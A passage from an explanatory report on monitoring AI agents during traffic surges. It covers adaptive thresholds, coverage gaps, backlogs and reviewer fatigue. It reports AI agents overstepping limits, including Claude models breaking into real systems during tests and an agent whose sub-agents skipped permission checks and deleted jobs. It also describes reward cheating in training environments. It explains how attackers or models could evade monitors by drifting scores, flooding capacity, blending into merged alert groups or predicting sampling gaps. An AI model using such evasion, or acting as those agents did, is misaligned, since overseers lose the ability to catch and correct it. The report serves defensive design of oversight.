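A slow rise is even less visible. If scores rise by *c* per case, the threshold has to rise by *c* per case on average to keep up. That requires η × (alert rate − α) = *c*, so

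alert rate = α + *c*/η.

The alert rate depends on how fast the scores are rising and not on how far they have already risen. Atarmla's simulations matched the formula at each of these speeds:

| Rise per case (standard deviations) | Cases needed to rise by 8 standard deviations | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16,000 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 12% |
| 0.002 | 4,000 | 14% |
| 0.004 | 2,000 | 18% |
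| 0.008 | 1,000 | 26% |

The formula holds until the scores rise by 0.045 per case, when the alert rate reaches 100%.

In another simulation, scores rose gradually by eight standard deviations, and the alert rate over a moving window never exceeded 0.14, against a target of 0.10. By the end, an average case had a score that fewer than one in a trillion cases would have reached at the start. A sudden jump of four standard deviations pushed the alert rate to 0.26 before it fell back.

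A change counts as slow if it is spread over many cases, however little time they take. The invented company handles 16,000 sessions in about 23 minutes on an ordinary day, so with this step size, a change that took less than half an hour would add only one percentage point to its alert rate.

These results describe a change in the whole stream of scores, such as a new model that takes slightly more risks in every session. A few harmful sessions among a million barely move the threshold, and the monitor still flags them if their scores stand out, but they are easier to miss once harmless activity has raised the threshold. An attacker could also raise it on purpose. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a run of 45 suspicious but harmless cases would raise it by 2.

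Operators can detect smaller changes if they set warning limits according to how much the alert rate actually varies by chance. The rule keeps correcting deviations, so the rate varies less than the usual formula for independent cases suggests. Over 800 cases, that formula gives a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points, but the true figure is 0.40. Atarmla compared limits based on the two figures, using a drift that added 1.6 points to the alert rate. The usual limits caught the drift in 12% of 40 runs, and the corrected limits caught it in all of them. Neither produced false warnings on streams without drift.

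Charting the threshold is even simpler. In the simulation with the eight-standard-deviation rise, the threshold climbed with the scores, so a chart would have clearly shown the rise, which was not visible in the alert rate.

### Harmful drift at twice the tolerated speed

Even with a perfect chart, the operator must decide whether a rise is harmful. Suppose harmless activity can move scores up or down by as much as *v* a day, and a detector of harmful drift must keep its false-warning rate low for every such movement. Atarmla proved that no detector can then catch harmful drift of up to 2*v* a day at a rate higher than its permitted false-warning rate, however large the total harmful drift becomes and however long the detector runs.

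To see why, suppose *v* is 1 point a day. As new users learn the product, their scores fall by 1 point a day, while a fault adds 2 points a day. The operator sees scores rise by 1 point a day, as they would if there were no fault and harmless scores were rising at that rate. The data are the same in both cases, so a detector can't warn about one more often than the other.

The step size affects how much drift an operator tolerates. If the operator treats any alert rate between 6% and 14% as normal, a rule with a step size of η = 0.05 can absorb drift of up to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 per case without causing concern. If every later check must also accept such drift as harmless, harmful drift of up to 0.004 per case can go undetected. A smaller step size would lower both figures, but the threshold would take longer to recover from legitimate changes.

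The factor of two depends on a worst case, in which harmless scores move at full speed in the opposite direction to the harmful drift. Atarmla acknowledges that a detector may do better on average if that case is unlikely. Before a launch, for instance, an operator may be confident that harmless scores will rise. If they can rise by 0 to *v* a day but can't fall, the same argument shows that harmful drift of up to *v* a day can stay hidden, instead of 2*v*.

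The proof also applies only to detectors that work from the scores. Reviewers' verdicts, users' complaints and injected test cases provide separate information, so they may reveal a harmful change that the scores can't.

### During and after a surge

Now suppose a surge raises every score by 2, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.05 as before. The threshold has to rise from 1.28 to 3.28. It can do this no faster than one alert at a time, and afterwards it can fall no faster than one quiet case at a time:

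- Rising takes at least 2 / 0.045 = 44.4 steps, so at least 45 cases.
- Falling takes at least 2 / 0.005 = 400 cases.

The threshold can therefore rise nine times as fast as it can fall. Both movements take longer in practice, because some cases during the rise are not alerts and some during the fall are. If we ignore random variation, the threshold covers half the distance in about 44 cases going up and 208 going down. It comes within 0.1 of its new level after about 260 cases going up and 560 going down.

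The rule protects reviewers from excess alerts during the surge. The old threshold would flag 76% of cases for as long as the surge lasted, while the self-adjusting one soon brings this back to 10%. But when scores return to normal, the threshold is still high and can miss harmful cases. Just after the peak, it flags only about one ordinary case in 2,000. If harmful cases have an average score of 3 and the same spread as harmless ones, the usual threshold flags 96% of them and the raised one flags 39%.

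The alert rate for the whole period does not show this. The threshold starts and ends at the same level, so a shortfall of about 40 alerts after the surge cancels out the 40 or so extra alerts at its start, and the average is still the planned 10%. Reviewers might also welcome the quiet days as a sign that the surge was over, even though an attacker would be especially likely to get through on those days.

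The threshold rises faster than it falls by a ratio of (1 − α)/α, which grows as the target alert rate α gets smaller. At a target of 0.02%, the ratio is about 5,000 to 1. With the same step size, the threshold would take about 40 cases to follow a shift of 2 upward and at least 200,000 to follow it back down. The invented company handles that many sessions in about five hours, but a company with 2,000 sessions a day would need 100 days. Slow recovery is therefore mainly a problem for monitors with little traffic or a very large shift. The invented company's launch was equivalent to a shift of only 0.19, so its threshold could recover much faster.

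The number of alerts still grows with traffic at a steady alert rate, so the company would also have to lower the target rate for the launch and raise it again afterwards.

### Removing the expected pattern first

The table shows several ways an operator can make a self-adjusting threshold safer, applied to the same surge and assuming the surge lasts long enough for the threshold to settle. In the third row, the operator expected scores to rise by 1.5 instead of 2.

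| | Cases flagged as the surge begins | Cases flagged once the threshold settles | Shortest recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 76% | 76% | None needed |
| Self-adjusting threshold | 76% | 10% | 400 cases |
| Expected rise of 1.5 removed first | 22% | 10% | 100 cases |
| Threshold may rise by at most 1 | 76% | 39% | 200 cases |
| Threshold reset as the surge ends | 76% | 10% | None needed |

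The operator removes the expected pattern by subtracting the forecast rise from each score during the surge, so the threshold only has to adjust to the forecast's error. If the forecast is too high, the monitor is too lenient when the surge begins instead of after it ends. If the surge never comes, subtracting 2 from every score makes the monitor needlessly lenient for at least 400 cases. A forecast based on past peaks also includes any harm that nobody noticed then in the normal pattern.

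Most experiments on seasonal data come from forecasting, where a wider forecast range corresponds to a higher alert threshold. Even *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019), which describes a system for monitoring fraud models, leaves highly seasonal data to future work.

Angelopoulos and colleagues added a forecast of a model's errors to the basic rule. For half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, this captured the daily pattern and avoided the very wide or infinite ranges that adaptive conformal inference sometimes gave. They also tested the method on official forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the original ranges missed the true number in eight weeks out of ten and the corrected ranges missed it in three, against a target of two. The correction used forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, most of which had the wave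 at around the same time, so the result is better evidence for learning from similar places than from earlier winters.

The same researchers warn that forecasting the errors can make results worse when no pattern is left to find, as they saw in some tests on Amazon's share price.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, also found that the benefit depends on the data. In German electricity use, their simple forecasting model made errors about five times as large on Mondays as on Saturdays. Giving more weight to past errors from the same day of the week made the prediction ranges 23% narrower than with adaptive conformal inference, and both methods' ranges contained the true value 89.7% of the time. But they tried this only after seeing earlier results, and across nine data series, calendar weights like these were no better on average.

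A simpler change helped more consistently. Opoku and Banahene divided each error by the average of the last 20, which needs no calendar. Over 36 test periods, the average gap between actual and target coverage (the share of true values inside the range) fell from 9.0 to 2.8 percentage points, while the ranges became about 20% wider. This is a good way to keep an alert rate steady, but a monitor that used it would adjust to harmful drift as readily as to harmless drift.

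They also recommend checking each season separately, because overall figures hid large differences in some of their tests. For a monitor, that means reporting alert rates and thresholds separately for the days before, during and after a surge, instead of as one average.

### Limits, resets and separate thresholds

Limiting how far the threshold can move also limits how much drift it can hide. If the threshold can rise by at most 1, an upward drift of eight standard deviations soon pushes it to the limit, and after that nearly every case becomes an alert. The drawback is that the rule no longer holds the alert rate at its target, so in the example surge reviewers would have to handle 39% of cases instead of 10%.

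The forecasting studies describe the same drawback. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that adaptive conformal inference loses its guarantee if the operator prevents it from giving infinite ranges. Opoku and Banahene used a version with such a limit, and its ranges contained the true value only 82.3% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. The small step size and some very short test periods also contributed to the shortfall.

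Resetting the threshold to its old value after the peak avoids the slow recovery, but the operator has to decide when the peak is over. In the example, resetting too early causes about 40 extra alerts as the threshold climbs back up, while a late reset leaves the threshold too high in the meantime. If reviewers can handle the extra alerts, it's safer to reset early. A launch may also permanently add users with higher scores. The old threshold would then be too low, and the rule would have to raise it again.

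An operator can avoid resets by keeping a separate self-adjusting threshold for each known state, such as day and night or ordinary days and holidays. The holiday threshold then stops adjusting when the holiday ends and resumes from the same value at the next one. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) presents a similar forecasting method. Sun and Yu argue that many sudden changes are predictable, and that a single adaptive rule makes errors when a change comes and then has to compensate for them.

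They compared the two approaches on hourly traffic and electricity data, with a target of 90%:

| | Single adaptive rule | Separate rule for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: true values inside the range | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Traffic: average width | 27.8 | 7.9 |
| Electricity: true values inside the range | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| Electricity: average width | 45.7 | 139.8 |

The single rule was at least as close to the target in both datasets. Separate rules gave much narrower ranges for traffic but much wider ones for electricity, where widths varied greatly between test series. The main advantage of separate rules was steadiness. In an example from the electricity data, the single rule's ranges were too wide at night and too narrow during the transitions between day and night, while the separate rules' ranges were more stable.

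In simulations, Sun and Yu's method coped well with wrong labels for the current state. When half the labels were wrong, the share of true values inside the range hardly changed, and the ranges were at most about 11% wider than with correct labels. However, each state needs enough data of its own. Thresholds for day and night get new data every day, but one for product launches might get only a few days of data a year and be badly out of date by the next launch.

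### A fixed threshold alongside

The operator can also count how many scores exceed a second, fixed threshold, without needing to send those alerts to reviewers. During a rise of eight standard deviations, the self-adjusting threshold would keep the alert rate near 10%, while the share of scores above the fixed threshold would climb to almost 100%.

This takes very little computing, but someone has to investigate when the two rates diverge. They will diverge in every surge, so the operator should compare the fixed count with the forecast and have reviewers sample the cases that only the fixed threshold flags. The limit on telling harmful drift from harmless drift applies here too.

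*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for stopping a language model's output when it may be unsafe, and found a fixed threshold simple and effective. It also warns that a monitor can be no better than the score it uses.

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and tried to detect the corruption from unusual errors in a model that predicted their next readings. The detectors missed slow corruption, but above a certain speed the detection rate rose sharply from almost 0 to almost 100%. They also missed corruption that rose and fell in a regular cycle, at every strength tested, because it barely affected the prediction errors. One kind of robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm.

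Hong's detectors compared errors with a fixed baseline from before the corruption began. The results are therefore better seen as a warning about fixed monitors than as an example of self-adjustment absorbing a fault, which is how Atarmla presents them. A fixed threshold can't catch a harmful change that doesn't affect the score.

A fixed reference can also be wrong for the traffic being monitored. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a detector for changes in AI safety classifiers' scores. The detector caught 87% of the changes, after about 40 steps on average. With mixed traffic like that of a live service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless the operator recalibrated the detector on representative traffic. A fixed monitor should therefore be based on data from past peaks, just as a seasonal threshold should.

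For a surge with a known date, it makes sense to combine these methods. The operator can set a seasonal threshold, let it adjust only within a narrow range, reset it on a planned date and count cases above a fixed threshold throughout. Teams that can wait to sort their alerts may not need a self-adjusting threshold, because a ranking made afresh each day is not slow to recover after a surge.

Reliable labels make a fixed threshold much more useful. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, studied a system that answers questions from documents by returning a set of possible answers. They fixed a threshold for each version of the system and kept a running measure of evidence that the correct answer was missing from the set too often. They didn't reset this measure when the system changed, so evidence could build up across versions. In tests, the method raised an alarm within 5,000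 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and raised no alarms in the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

This works because each question has a known correct answer, and most agent sessions don't have one. The operator of an AI monitor could apply the same idea to a random sample of sessions that reviewers have labelled, but harm is so rare that the operator would also need to inject test cases.

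## Keeping coverage and review going at the peak

A threshold applies only to sessions that the monitor has scored. In a large surge, more sessions may arrive than the monitor can score, and it may flag more than reviewers can read. An operator can sometimes rent extra computing power within minutes, but a new reviewer needs training, so the operator needs a different plan for each shortage.

### When the monitor can't score everything

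Suppose the invented company's monitor can score 1,500,000 sessions a day, which is more than enough for an ordinary day but only half the number on launch day. The company can score a random half of the launch-day sessions, score all of them but finish late, let actions go ahead unscored whenever the monitor is busy, or hold each action until the monitor has scored it.

Scoring only a random half of sessions reduces the number of harmful sessions caught more when reviewers start with the highest scores than when they pick alerts at random. The half contains about 10 of the 20 harmful sessions, and the monitor flags 8 of those. Reviewers who pick at random still catch about 3, the same as with full scoring, because they already had more alerts than they could read and the harmful share of the alerts hasn't changed. Reviewers who start with the highest scores catch about 7 instead of 13.

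If the company scores everything late, a five-day launch leaves 7,500,000 sessions unscored. The monitor can score 500,000 more sessions a day than arrive on an ordinary day, so it needs 15 days to catch up. The company must keep complete records until then.

When checks are late, a harmful session can go unnoticed for months. In a 2026 case that did not involve a surge, some Claude models, made by the AI developer Anthropic, broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites the company's own account that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

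The right choice depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action:

| | Reversible action, such as editing a file with saved versions | Irreversible action, such as sending a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Score a sample | Acceptable for a short time | Harm in the unscored share goes through |
| Score everything late | Usually the best choice | Reveals the damage but can't prevent it |
| Let through unscored | Acceptable only if scoring follows | The worst choice |
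| Hold until scored | Stops work for little benefit | The safest choice |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes a similar distinction, relying on later review for actions that people can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of catching a misbehaving model. But a bad edit becomes harder to undo once other people build on it or the company ships the software, so late scoring needs a deadline.

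An operator can sort actions this way before the surge. If 2% of the company's launch sessions, or 60,000, attempt something irreversible, the monitor can easily score those first. It then has capacity for about half of the others, and nobody has to wait long.

Attackers can exploit a busy monitor whether unscored actions go through or wait. If actions go through, an attacker can flood the monitor with junk and then act without being scored. If actions wait, the same flood stops honest customers' work. Limiting each customer's share of the monitor's capacity makes both attacks harder.

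### How Anthropic divides its monitoring

Operators also limit scoring on ordinary days. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scoring rates for the company's internal use of AI agents. One monitor reads only what the model writes in a step, including its reasoning. Another also reads what came before that step, which takes longer but provides context.

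| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share scored |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written-out reasoning, in the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other steps with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Steps that might take a consequential action, in common coding-agent software | Output and context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Output and context | 0.2% |
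| All traffic | Output and context | An extra 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads context also checks everything the output-only monitor flags. The rates apply to most internal users and match those in Anthropic's April update. The system doesn't cover some non-coding uses, although Anthropic logs most of them.

A monitor that checks 25% of steps will still check most longer sessions at least once. If it picks each step independently, the chance that it checks at least one of *n* steps is 1 − 0.75<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 76% for five steps and 94% for ten. A late step's context includes the earlier steps, so one check can reveal something that happened much earlier. However, a harmful action in the last step has only a 25% chance of being checked. At a 0.2% rate, even a 100-step session has only an 18% chance of being checked at all.

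Automated filters then narrow the flagged sessions, and researchers read about 50 a week. Anthropic does not present these rates as a response to a surge. But if agent use tripled and researchers still read 50 sessions a week, they would read a third of the share they read now.

Anthropic acknowledges that an AI model with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess. thezvi objects to leaving any activity entirely unmonitored and suggests giving every output a small random chance of being checked. The 0.02% rate comes close to this and would come closer if Anthropic applied it consistently.

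### Counting coverage without the monitor

A monitor's log records how many sessions it scored but not how many took place, so an operator can't calculate coverage from it alone. If half of the company's launch sessions never reach the monitor and it scores all the rest, the log shows no failures and coverage looks complete. The operator has to get the total from another source, such as the billing system or the servers that start the sessions.

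Matching individual session numbers is better than comparing totals because it shows which sessions are missing. The operator should also count scores that arrived without an error. Some software assigns a default score of zero when a check times out, so an overloaded monitor could make unread sessions look harmless.

Anthropic had a gap of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, though a setting caused it rather than a surge. Classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the August Risk Report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting, intended only for internal use, turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers flagged.

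That comes to about 400,000 exchanges a day. Comparing exchanges with completed checks would have shown zero coverage on the first day, but only if the count had included these platforms. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not treated them as a source of risk.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could have a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 recognises such misuse. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

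Another gap in monitoring was discovered only because an agent caused damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

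The rates in the table describe the system as of July, and coverage has since grown. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its later review covered most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. It had also added to its tests a classifier that blocks attempts to escape before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later made oversight of agents one of three measures that Anthropic shares with the public, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

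Outsiders have already estimated coverage at OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks with access to the company's code and the monitor's settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff. This work produced the estimate of 75% to 94% coverage for OpenAI's strongest models, which applies to the system through July 21, before OpenAI finished expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

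An operator should report coverage separately from the detection rate, because a monitor can be excellent on the sessions it reads but read too few sessions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test claims about coverage and detection separately.

### How long a backlog lasts

More computing power can restore coverage, but the same reviewers then receive more alerts. On each day of the company's surge, 966 alerts remain unread, so a five-day launch leaves a backlog of 4,830. On an ordinary day, the team can read only 34 more alerts than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take 4,830 / 34, or about 142 days, which is from early August until around Christmas.

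The team should read new alerts first and use only its spare time for the backlog. If it read the oldest alerts first, the first alert after the launch would wait behind 4,830 others, which would take 19 days to read at 250 a day. Every later alert would also wait, even though traffic was back to normal.

To clear the backlog within two weeks, the company would have to read 345 old alerts a day as well as 216 new ones, more than twice its capacity. Whether the extra review is worth paying for depends on how reviewers chose alerts during the surge. The backlog contains about 64 harmful sessions if they chose at random, but about 14 if they read the highest-scored alerts first. In the second case, the company might read a sample and close the rest, but it should record how many alerts it closed unread.

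Waiting times also grow before a team reaches its limit, because alerts arrive irregularly and some take much longer to review than others. Reviewers can't get ahead on the next cluster of alerts when the queue is empty, and the busier they are, the fewer quiet periods they have for catching up.

The simplest model of a queue treats the team as one fast reviewer who works around the clock, with alerts arriving at random moments and review times that vary widely. If *u* is the share of capacity in use,

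average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time.

The company's team finishes 250 alerts a day, or one every 5.8 minutes.

| Alerts a day | Capacity in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 80% | 23 minutes |
| 216 | 86% | 37 minutes |
| 240 | 96% | 2.3 hours |
| 248 | 99% | 12 hours |
| 250 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 216 to 240 alerts adds 11% to the load but almost quadruples the wait. With several people reviewing instead of one, alerts wait less when the load is light and about as long when it is near the limit. Real alerts also bunch together at busy hours, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. A team that must respond to alerts within the hour therefore can't plan to use all of its capacity, even if the daily totals seem to fit.

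### What experiments show about tired reviewers

So far, the company's reviewers have recognised every harmful session they read. Surveys by security companies, however, often suggest that real reviewers are overwhelmed. In Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection*, 2,000 security analysts put the average at 4,484 alerts a day and said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. One reason for caution is that Vectra sells threat-detection software. More importantly, the figures are analysts' estimates of their own workload and don't show how many attacks they failed to recognise.

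Layman and Roden measured performance directly in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023). Participants judged whether simulated security alarms were real. False alarms made up 50% of the alarms shown to one group and 86% of those shown to the other. Comparing medians, the 86% group took 40% longer and had 47% lower precision (the share of alarms judged real that were real). The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

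The lower precision may not reflect fatigue. An analyst who recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, a fall of about half without any change in skill. The extra time is more worrying, because if reviews at the company took 40% longer during a surge, the team could read about 180 alerts a day instead of 250.

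In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the clinical alarms, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had set off more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. This fits alert fatigue, but the study was observational. A patient whose alarms sound constantly may also be on a busier ward, and the researchers point out that workload could explain part of the delay.

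The strongest experimental evidence shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

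The exact percentages from these experiments may not carry over, because reading an agent's record takes far longer than looking at a picture, and reviewers know that a monitor has already flagged it. But people in the experiments missed more targets when targets were rarer, and the harmful share of the company's alerts falls from 7.4% to 1.3% in the surge. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful sessions they read, those who started with the highest scores would catch about 9 instead of 13. Ranking also lets reviewers see real cases more often, because about 5% of the top 250 alerts are harmful, compared with 1.3% of all alerts.

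A later paper, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007), attributes the misses mainly to a greater readiness to answer "no" rather than a weaker ability to see the difference. Several attempts to correct this in experiments failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. A review team could hold such sessions at the start of each shift during a surge, although they may not work as well for long records as for pictures.

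### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how many of the 20 harmful sessions reviewers catch on one day of the company's surge with each remedy alone. It again assumes that they recognise every harmful session they read. The last column uses the bell-curve example, with reviewers starting at the highest scores.

| Remedy | Alerts left to review | Reviews available | Caught, random order | Caught, highest scores first |
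|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,216 | 250 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Twice as many reviewers | 1,216 | 500 | 6.6 | 14.5 |
| Merge 600 false alerts that share a cause | 616 | 245 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| Second filter that drops 90% of false alerts and 20% of real ones | 133 | 250 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Admit only half of the new sessions | 716 | 250 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Keep 25 reviews for a random sample | 1,216 | 225 | 3.0 | 13.0 |

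Once reviewers sort the queue by score, none of the other remedies adds much, because the monitor flags only 16 harmful sessions. If a new feature makes the scores unreliable, the results move towards those in the random-order column, and the other remedies matter much more.

#### Extra reviewers

If each reviewer can examine 25 alerts a day, the company has ten reviewers and would need 49 to read every alert. Hiring 39 more people for five days is unrealistic, so most would have to come from other teams and be trained before the launch. Large companies can move staff on this scale. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. These engineers were strengthening systems, not reading alerts, but a review team would also benefit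 from clear conditions for ending the arrangement.

Inexperienced reviewers may dismiss harmful sessions or pass every doubtful one to the experts, who then have a second queue. Suppose a team doubles by adding ten new reviewers, and sessions are read in random order. If the new reviewers recognised 60% of the harmful sessions they read, they would add about 2 catches a day, instead of the 3.3 they would add if they recognised them all. Training also takes experienced reviewers' time, so it must finish before the surge begins. Every department is busy during a launch, and many people are away at Christmas, which ransomware gangs may count on.

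#### Merging duplicate alerts

A surge often produces hundreds of alerts with the same cause, such as a new feature that uses an unfamiliar tool. Grouping them lets a reviewer read a few and close the rest together. The table is based on a hypothetical group of 600 false alerts, of which the reviewer reads five.

The remedy fails when a harmful session lands in the group. If 3 of the 600 were harmful, a reviewer who read five at random would have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. An attacker who knew about the new feature could get into the group by triggering alerts that look like its harmless ones. Merging repeated alerts about one customer is safer because the reviewer sees more of that customer's behaviour. The operator should group sessions from different customers only if they match on what the agent did and what it could access, and should review separately any session that differs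 in either.

#### A second automated filter

A second filter rereads the alerts and removes those that seem harmless. If reviewers read alerts in random order, adding this filter nearly quadruples the number of harmful sessions the company catches. Sorting the queue works slightly better, because the filter permanently drops a fifth of the real cases. The filter does more damage on an ordinary day, when reviewers could read all 216 alerts and catch 16 harmful sessions, because it reduces that to about 13. An operator should therefore use the filter to reorder the queue, or let it drop alerts only when there are more than reviewers can read.

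The reliability of such filters is uncertain, even with Anthropic's figures. In April, a filter applied after its context-reading monitor removed 95% of the monitor's flags. Anthropic tested the filter by inserting five harmful-looking sessions from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, that result is compatible with a true pass-through rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The filter also held back two real incidents in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because the filter emphasised other kinds of risk. Anthropic regularly updates its filters without measuring how many real cases each update loses.

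The August report's results were less favourable. According to thezvi, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it lost most of the harmful cases that the first monitor had caught. Random losses would be tolerable if a misbehaving model gave the monitor many chances to catch it, but missing the same kind of harm every time is more dangerous. Using a similar AI model for both stages makes such consistent misses more likely, since a disguise that gets past one may get past the other.

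#### Slowing the activity

An operator that can't expand review can reduce the amount that needs reviewing, for example by using a waiting list for a launch. To stay within 250 alerts a day, however, the company could accept only 34 more than its usual 216. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, that allows 68,000 new sessions a day, but customers want 2,000,000. If the company doubled the review team, it could admit 568,000 a day and spread the five days' demand over about 18 days.

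In April 2026, Anthropic took the more drastic step of freezing all changes to its live training environments for about a month. These environments are sets of tasks with automatic grading, and Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them for flaws that reward cheating. A person had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process and required a new certificate for each repaired environment. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and brought them back only after repairs.

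Although the freeze gave reviewers time, Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether fatigue caused these mistakes. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A company can usually pause internal work more easily than it can turn away paying customers. Customers may go to a competitor or find a route that the monitor doesn't cover, and managers will want to lift the limit just when demand is highest. Before the launch, the operator should agree on the limit and who may change it. It should also admit people from the waiting list gradually, so that they don't cause a second surge.

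#### A random sample at every load

All the other remedies rely on somebody's idea of what looks harmful. A random sample of all sessions, including those that raised no alert, can reveal problems that nobody expected. The company could reserve 25 of its 250 daily reviews for this. If reviewers otherwise start with the highest scores, they would miss about one more harmful session every five days because of the sample.

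Harm is too rare for the sample to measure the detection rate, but the sample can reveal a widespread fault. If a new model behaved badly in 3% of sessions without raising alerts, the 125 sessions sampled over five days would have a 98% chance of including at least one bad session.

Managers are likely to cut this sample first, because nearly every session in it is harmless and the alert queue looks more urgent. Reviewers may also skim sessions that no monitor has flagged. The operator can make the sample a fixed part of each shift and draw it from the independent count of sessions instead of the monitor's log. The sample then includes sessions the monitor never received, and reviewers can identify these gaps in coverage by the missing scores.

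## Updating the model before and after a surge

Reviewers' verdicts also serve as labels for retraining the model, so a shortage of reviewers limits what it can learn. During a surge, behaviour changes faster than usual while labels cover a smaller share of it. The operator then has to decide whether to update the model.

### Quick verdicts and slow disputes

A fraud team gets its quick labels from investigators' calls to cardholders. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators check all of a card's recent payments, so one call can produce several labels. For every other payment, the team waits a set time and counts the payment as genuine if nobody has disputed it. Most labels come from this rule, although it mislabels any fraud that the cardholder never notices.

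Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a waiting time of 7 days in most of their experiments and 15 days in others. In practice, payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). The table applies three waiting times to the 2026 season.

| Day on which the team uses the model | Latest fully labelled payments, 7-day wait | 30-day wait | 120-day wait |
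|---|---|---|---|
| Black Friday, November 27 | November 20 | October 28 | July 30 |
| Christmas Eve | December 17 | November 24 | August 26 |
| January 15 | January 8 | December 16 | September 17 |

With a 30-day wait, the labels for Black Friday are complete on December 27, when most of the holiday shopping is over. Until then, the team has to rely almost entirely on the investigators' verdicts to see how fraud has changed.

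### Why the quick verdicts are a biased sample

A delay in labels that affects all payments alike only makes an estimate of the model's performance out of date, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains. The estimate becomes biased when the chance of getting a label depends on the model's decision or on whether the case was harmful, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares this to verification bias in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they never find out how many ill patients the first test missed.

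Investigators' verdicts have the same gap. They cover only the payments the model scored highest, so they can correct false alarms but rarely reveal fraud the model missed. If thieves switch to a tactic that scores low, investigators don't look at those payments, and the scores stay low until disputes come in.

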